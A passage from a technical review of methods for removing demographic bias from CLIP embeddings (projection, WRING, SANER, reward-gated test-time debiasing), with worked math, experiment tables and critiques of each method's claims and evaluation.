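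$$\frac{1}{\lVert v-P_Cv\rVert}\,\text{bias}(v) + \frac{(P_Cv)\cdot(d_2-d_1)}{\lVert v-P_Cv\rVert}$$

The first term is larger than the original bias because projection shortens the query, and the cosine divides by this shorter length. The second term can increase or reduce the bias. If the two attributes occupy perpendicular subspaces, the second term is zero, and projection amplifies every existing bias in the other attribute as long as it removes some component of the query. Gerych and colleagues argue that most concepts are close to perpendicular because random directions in a high-dimensional space are.

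Their alternative, WRING (Weighted Rotational Debiasing), replaces the removed component with a neutral one of the same length:

$$v' = v-P_Cv+\lVert P_Cv\rVert\,w, \qquad w\propto A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

The columns of $A$ are the group directions, and $w$ is the unit vector in their span that is equally similar to all of them. The query keeps its length, so a bias in a perpendicular subspace doesn't change.

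Suppose a query about dogs has a component of 0.6 towards indoor scenes and 0.3 towards labradors. The table compares WRING with two kinds of projection, each followed by rescaling.

| Edit | Indoors | Outdoors | Labrador | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Project out both backgrounds | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Project out their difference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
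| WRING | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Projecting out both background directions raises the labrador component by 25%, compared with 10% for projecting out only their difference. For two groups with directions of equal length, $w$ points to their midpoint, and projecting out the difference gives $v-P_Cv+(w\cdot v)\,w$ before rescaling. WRING's result differs from this only in the coefficient of $w$. Much of WRING's advantage in the example therefore comes from keeping the component the two groups share, which an ordinary projection can also keep.

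The proof also matters less for image search than it seems to, because the amplification factor can't change the ranking. As with embedding arithmetic, rescaling a query leaves the images in the same order. Projection can still change the ranking, because the order then depends on the remaining components. For example, if breed was one of several influences on the ranking, removing background gives breed more weight.

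### The WRING experiments

Gerych and colleagues tested three CLIP models on images of faces from FairFace and CelebA, dogs of different breeds against different backgrounds, and fashion products. For faces, the queries were words such as "ambitious" and "exotic". They built attribute directions either from prompts or from the average embeddings of labelled images. They then removed one attribute and measured how far each group's share of the top results differed from its share of the dataset, both for that attribute and for another.

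In the table, each cell gives the remaining disparity in the targeted attribute, then the signed change in the untargeted one.

| Edit | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 (LAION) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| Projection, text directions | 0.150, −0.6% | 0.161, −0.3% | 0.162, +0.6% |
| WRING, text directions | 0.152, −0.8% | 0.158, +1.0% | 0.153, +0.3% |
| Projection, image directions | 0.048, +26.7% | 0.047, +20.8% | 0.040, +5.3% |
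| WRING, image directions | 0.048, +0.4% | 0.045, −1.5% | 0.044, +1.6% |

With image directions, WRING reduced the targeted disparity as much as projection and hardly changed the disparity for the other attribute. Projection increased that other disparity substantially in two of the models, although the results varied widely, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 points. The pattern was similar when WRING replaced the projection in BendVLM.

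Text directions barely reduced the targeted disparity and increased it in two models. They also did not affect the other attribute, but this is expected of an edit that changes so little. Getting WRING's benefits therefore requires images with attribute labels.

The amplification factor is too small to explain the increases of 21% and 27%. Based on the average cosines given earlier for CLIP, a text query's cosine with the mean image embedding is about 0.22, so removing that component scales up the rest by only 2 or 3%. A more likely cause is that the projection removed the groups' whole average embeddings, including the large part that all images share. Projecting out only the difference between the groups would test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

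WRING had less of an advantage in classification. The researchers removed gender from a hair-colour classifier on CelebA and measured worst-group accuracy, forming the groups by gender and then by three other attributes.

| Edit | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Projection | 78.9% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| WRING | 80.6% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

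For the untargeted attributes, WRING and projection differed by less than a point. The accuracy gap between skin-tone groups grew from 5.3 points to 8.9 with WRING and to 6.4 with projection.

The claim that WRING consistently maintains accuracy is also too strong. On the fashion images, using WRING with image directions to remove colour from the LAION model lowered accuracy in searches for tops from 81% to 63%. Because WRING edits the queries, the attribute can still be recovered from the image embeddings.

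### When the query names the attribute

Someone who searches for "a female firefighter" wants to see women, but projecting gender out of every query removes the effect of the word "female" along with the stereotype about firefighters. *SANER* (Hirota, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows an image generator drawing men for "a female doctor" after gender was projected out of its CLIP text embeddings.

SANER trains a small network to correct text embeddings. It replaces "woman" with "person" in a caption such as "A woman is eating salad", and trains the network to make the neutral version's embedding equally similar to those of the male and female versions. A second loss keeps the embedding of the original caption close to what it was. Training needs captioned images but no attribute labels. At inference, the network edits every query, so preserving the gender information in a query that specifies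 "female" depends on how well the network learned to leave such captions unchanged.

On FairFace, SANER reduced MaxSkew for gender in occupation queries from 0.337 to 0.145. If the fair share is one half, this corresponds to a drop in the more common gender's share from about 70% to 58%. Projection raised MaxSkew to 0.374, which corresponds to a share of about 73%, although it reduced skew for adjectives and activities.

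*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, published in July 2026, decides for each query whether to debias at all. It finds the image $y^*$ that best matches the query $q$ and debiases if

$$S(q,y^*) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}S(a,y^*) < 0.02$$

where $S$ is the cosine similarity and $A$ contains prompts such as "a photo of a male person". The idea is that if these prompts match the image nearly as well as the query does, the match may owe much to demographic cues. The method then adjusts the query's encoder for a few training steps, rewarding a good match and, if the gate is open, a balanced set of results. It resets the encoder before the next query.

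The gate prevents a large loss of accuracy. With ViT-B/16 and age as the attribute, debiasing every input gave a MaxSkew of 0.149 on UTKFace but only 54.0% accuracy on ImageNet. With the gate, MaxSkew was 0.151 and accuracy was 70.4%. This accuracy is above plain CLIP's 68.3% mainly because a larger CLIP model supplies the reward. In a test on gender with a reward model of the same size, accuracy was 68.7%.

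The gate opened for 99.9% of the queries on UTKFace and 0.1% of those on ImageNet. It therefore mostly distinguishes people from objects. It does not distinguish queries that need debiasing from queries that name a gender, so it also opens for "a photo of a male doctor". The reward for a good match protects such queries. On FACET, the share of the top ten results with the requested gender fell only from 69.2% to 67.2% with that reward, but fell to 53.2% when the researchers left it out and debiased every query.

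A simple check for gendered words would protect these queries with less computation than the adaptive method, which takes 467 milliseconds when the gate is open and 111 when it is closed. Plain CLIP takes 4.5 milliseconds.

### Bias in a whole dataset and in its parts

All these outcome measures average over a dataset, so opposite errors can cancel out. For example, a search may return equal numbers of men and women overall, even though most of the people shown in kitchens are women and most of those in workshops are men.

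*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 unedited CLIP models on 4,614 photographs of people, measuring how unequally each model retrieved the right captions for different groups. The study then clustered the images in each model's embedding space and kept five sets of at least 100 images that the models grouped together. The table shows how well a model's rank on the whole collection predicted its rank within each set, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

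| Set of images | Gender bias | Skin-tone bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | – |

Only the correlations for watermarked photographs were statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures of guitars.

Noise probably explains some of this disagreement. A set of 100 images may contain only 50 men and 50 women, and retrieval rates based on so few people can easily be off by several points. Ramos and colleagues could have estimated this noise by splitting each set in half and comparing the ranks. Even so, a low average is poor evidence that a model treats people equally in one kind of photograph. Someone who edits embeddings for a search engine of concert pictures would need to measure skew on concert pictures, using enough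 of them to tell a real difference from chance.
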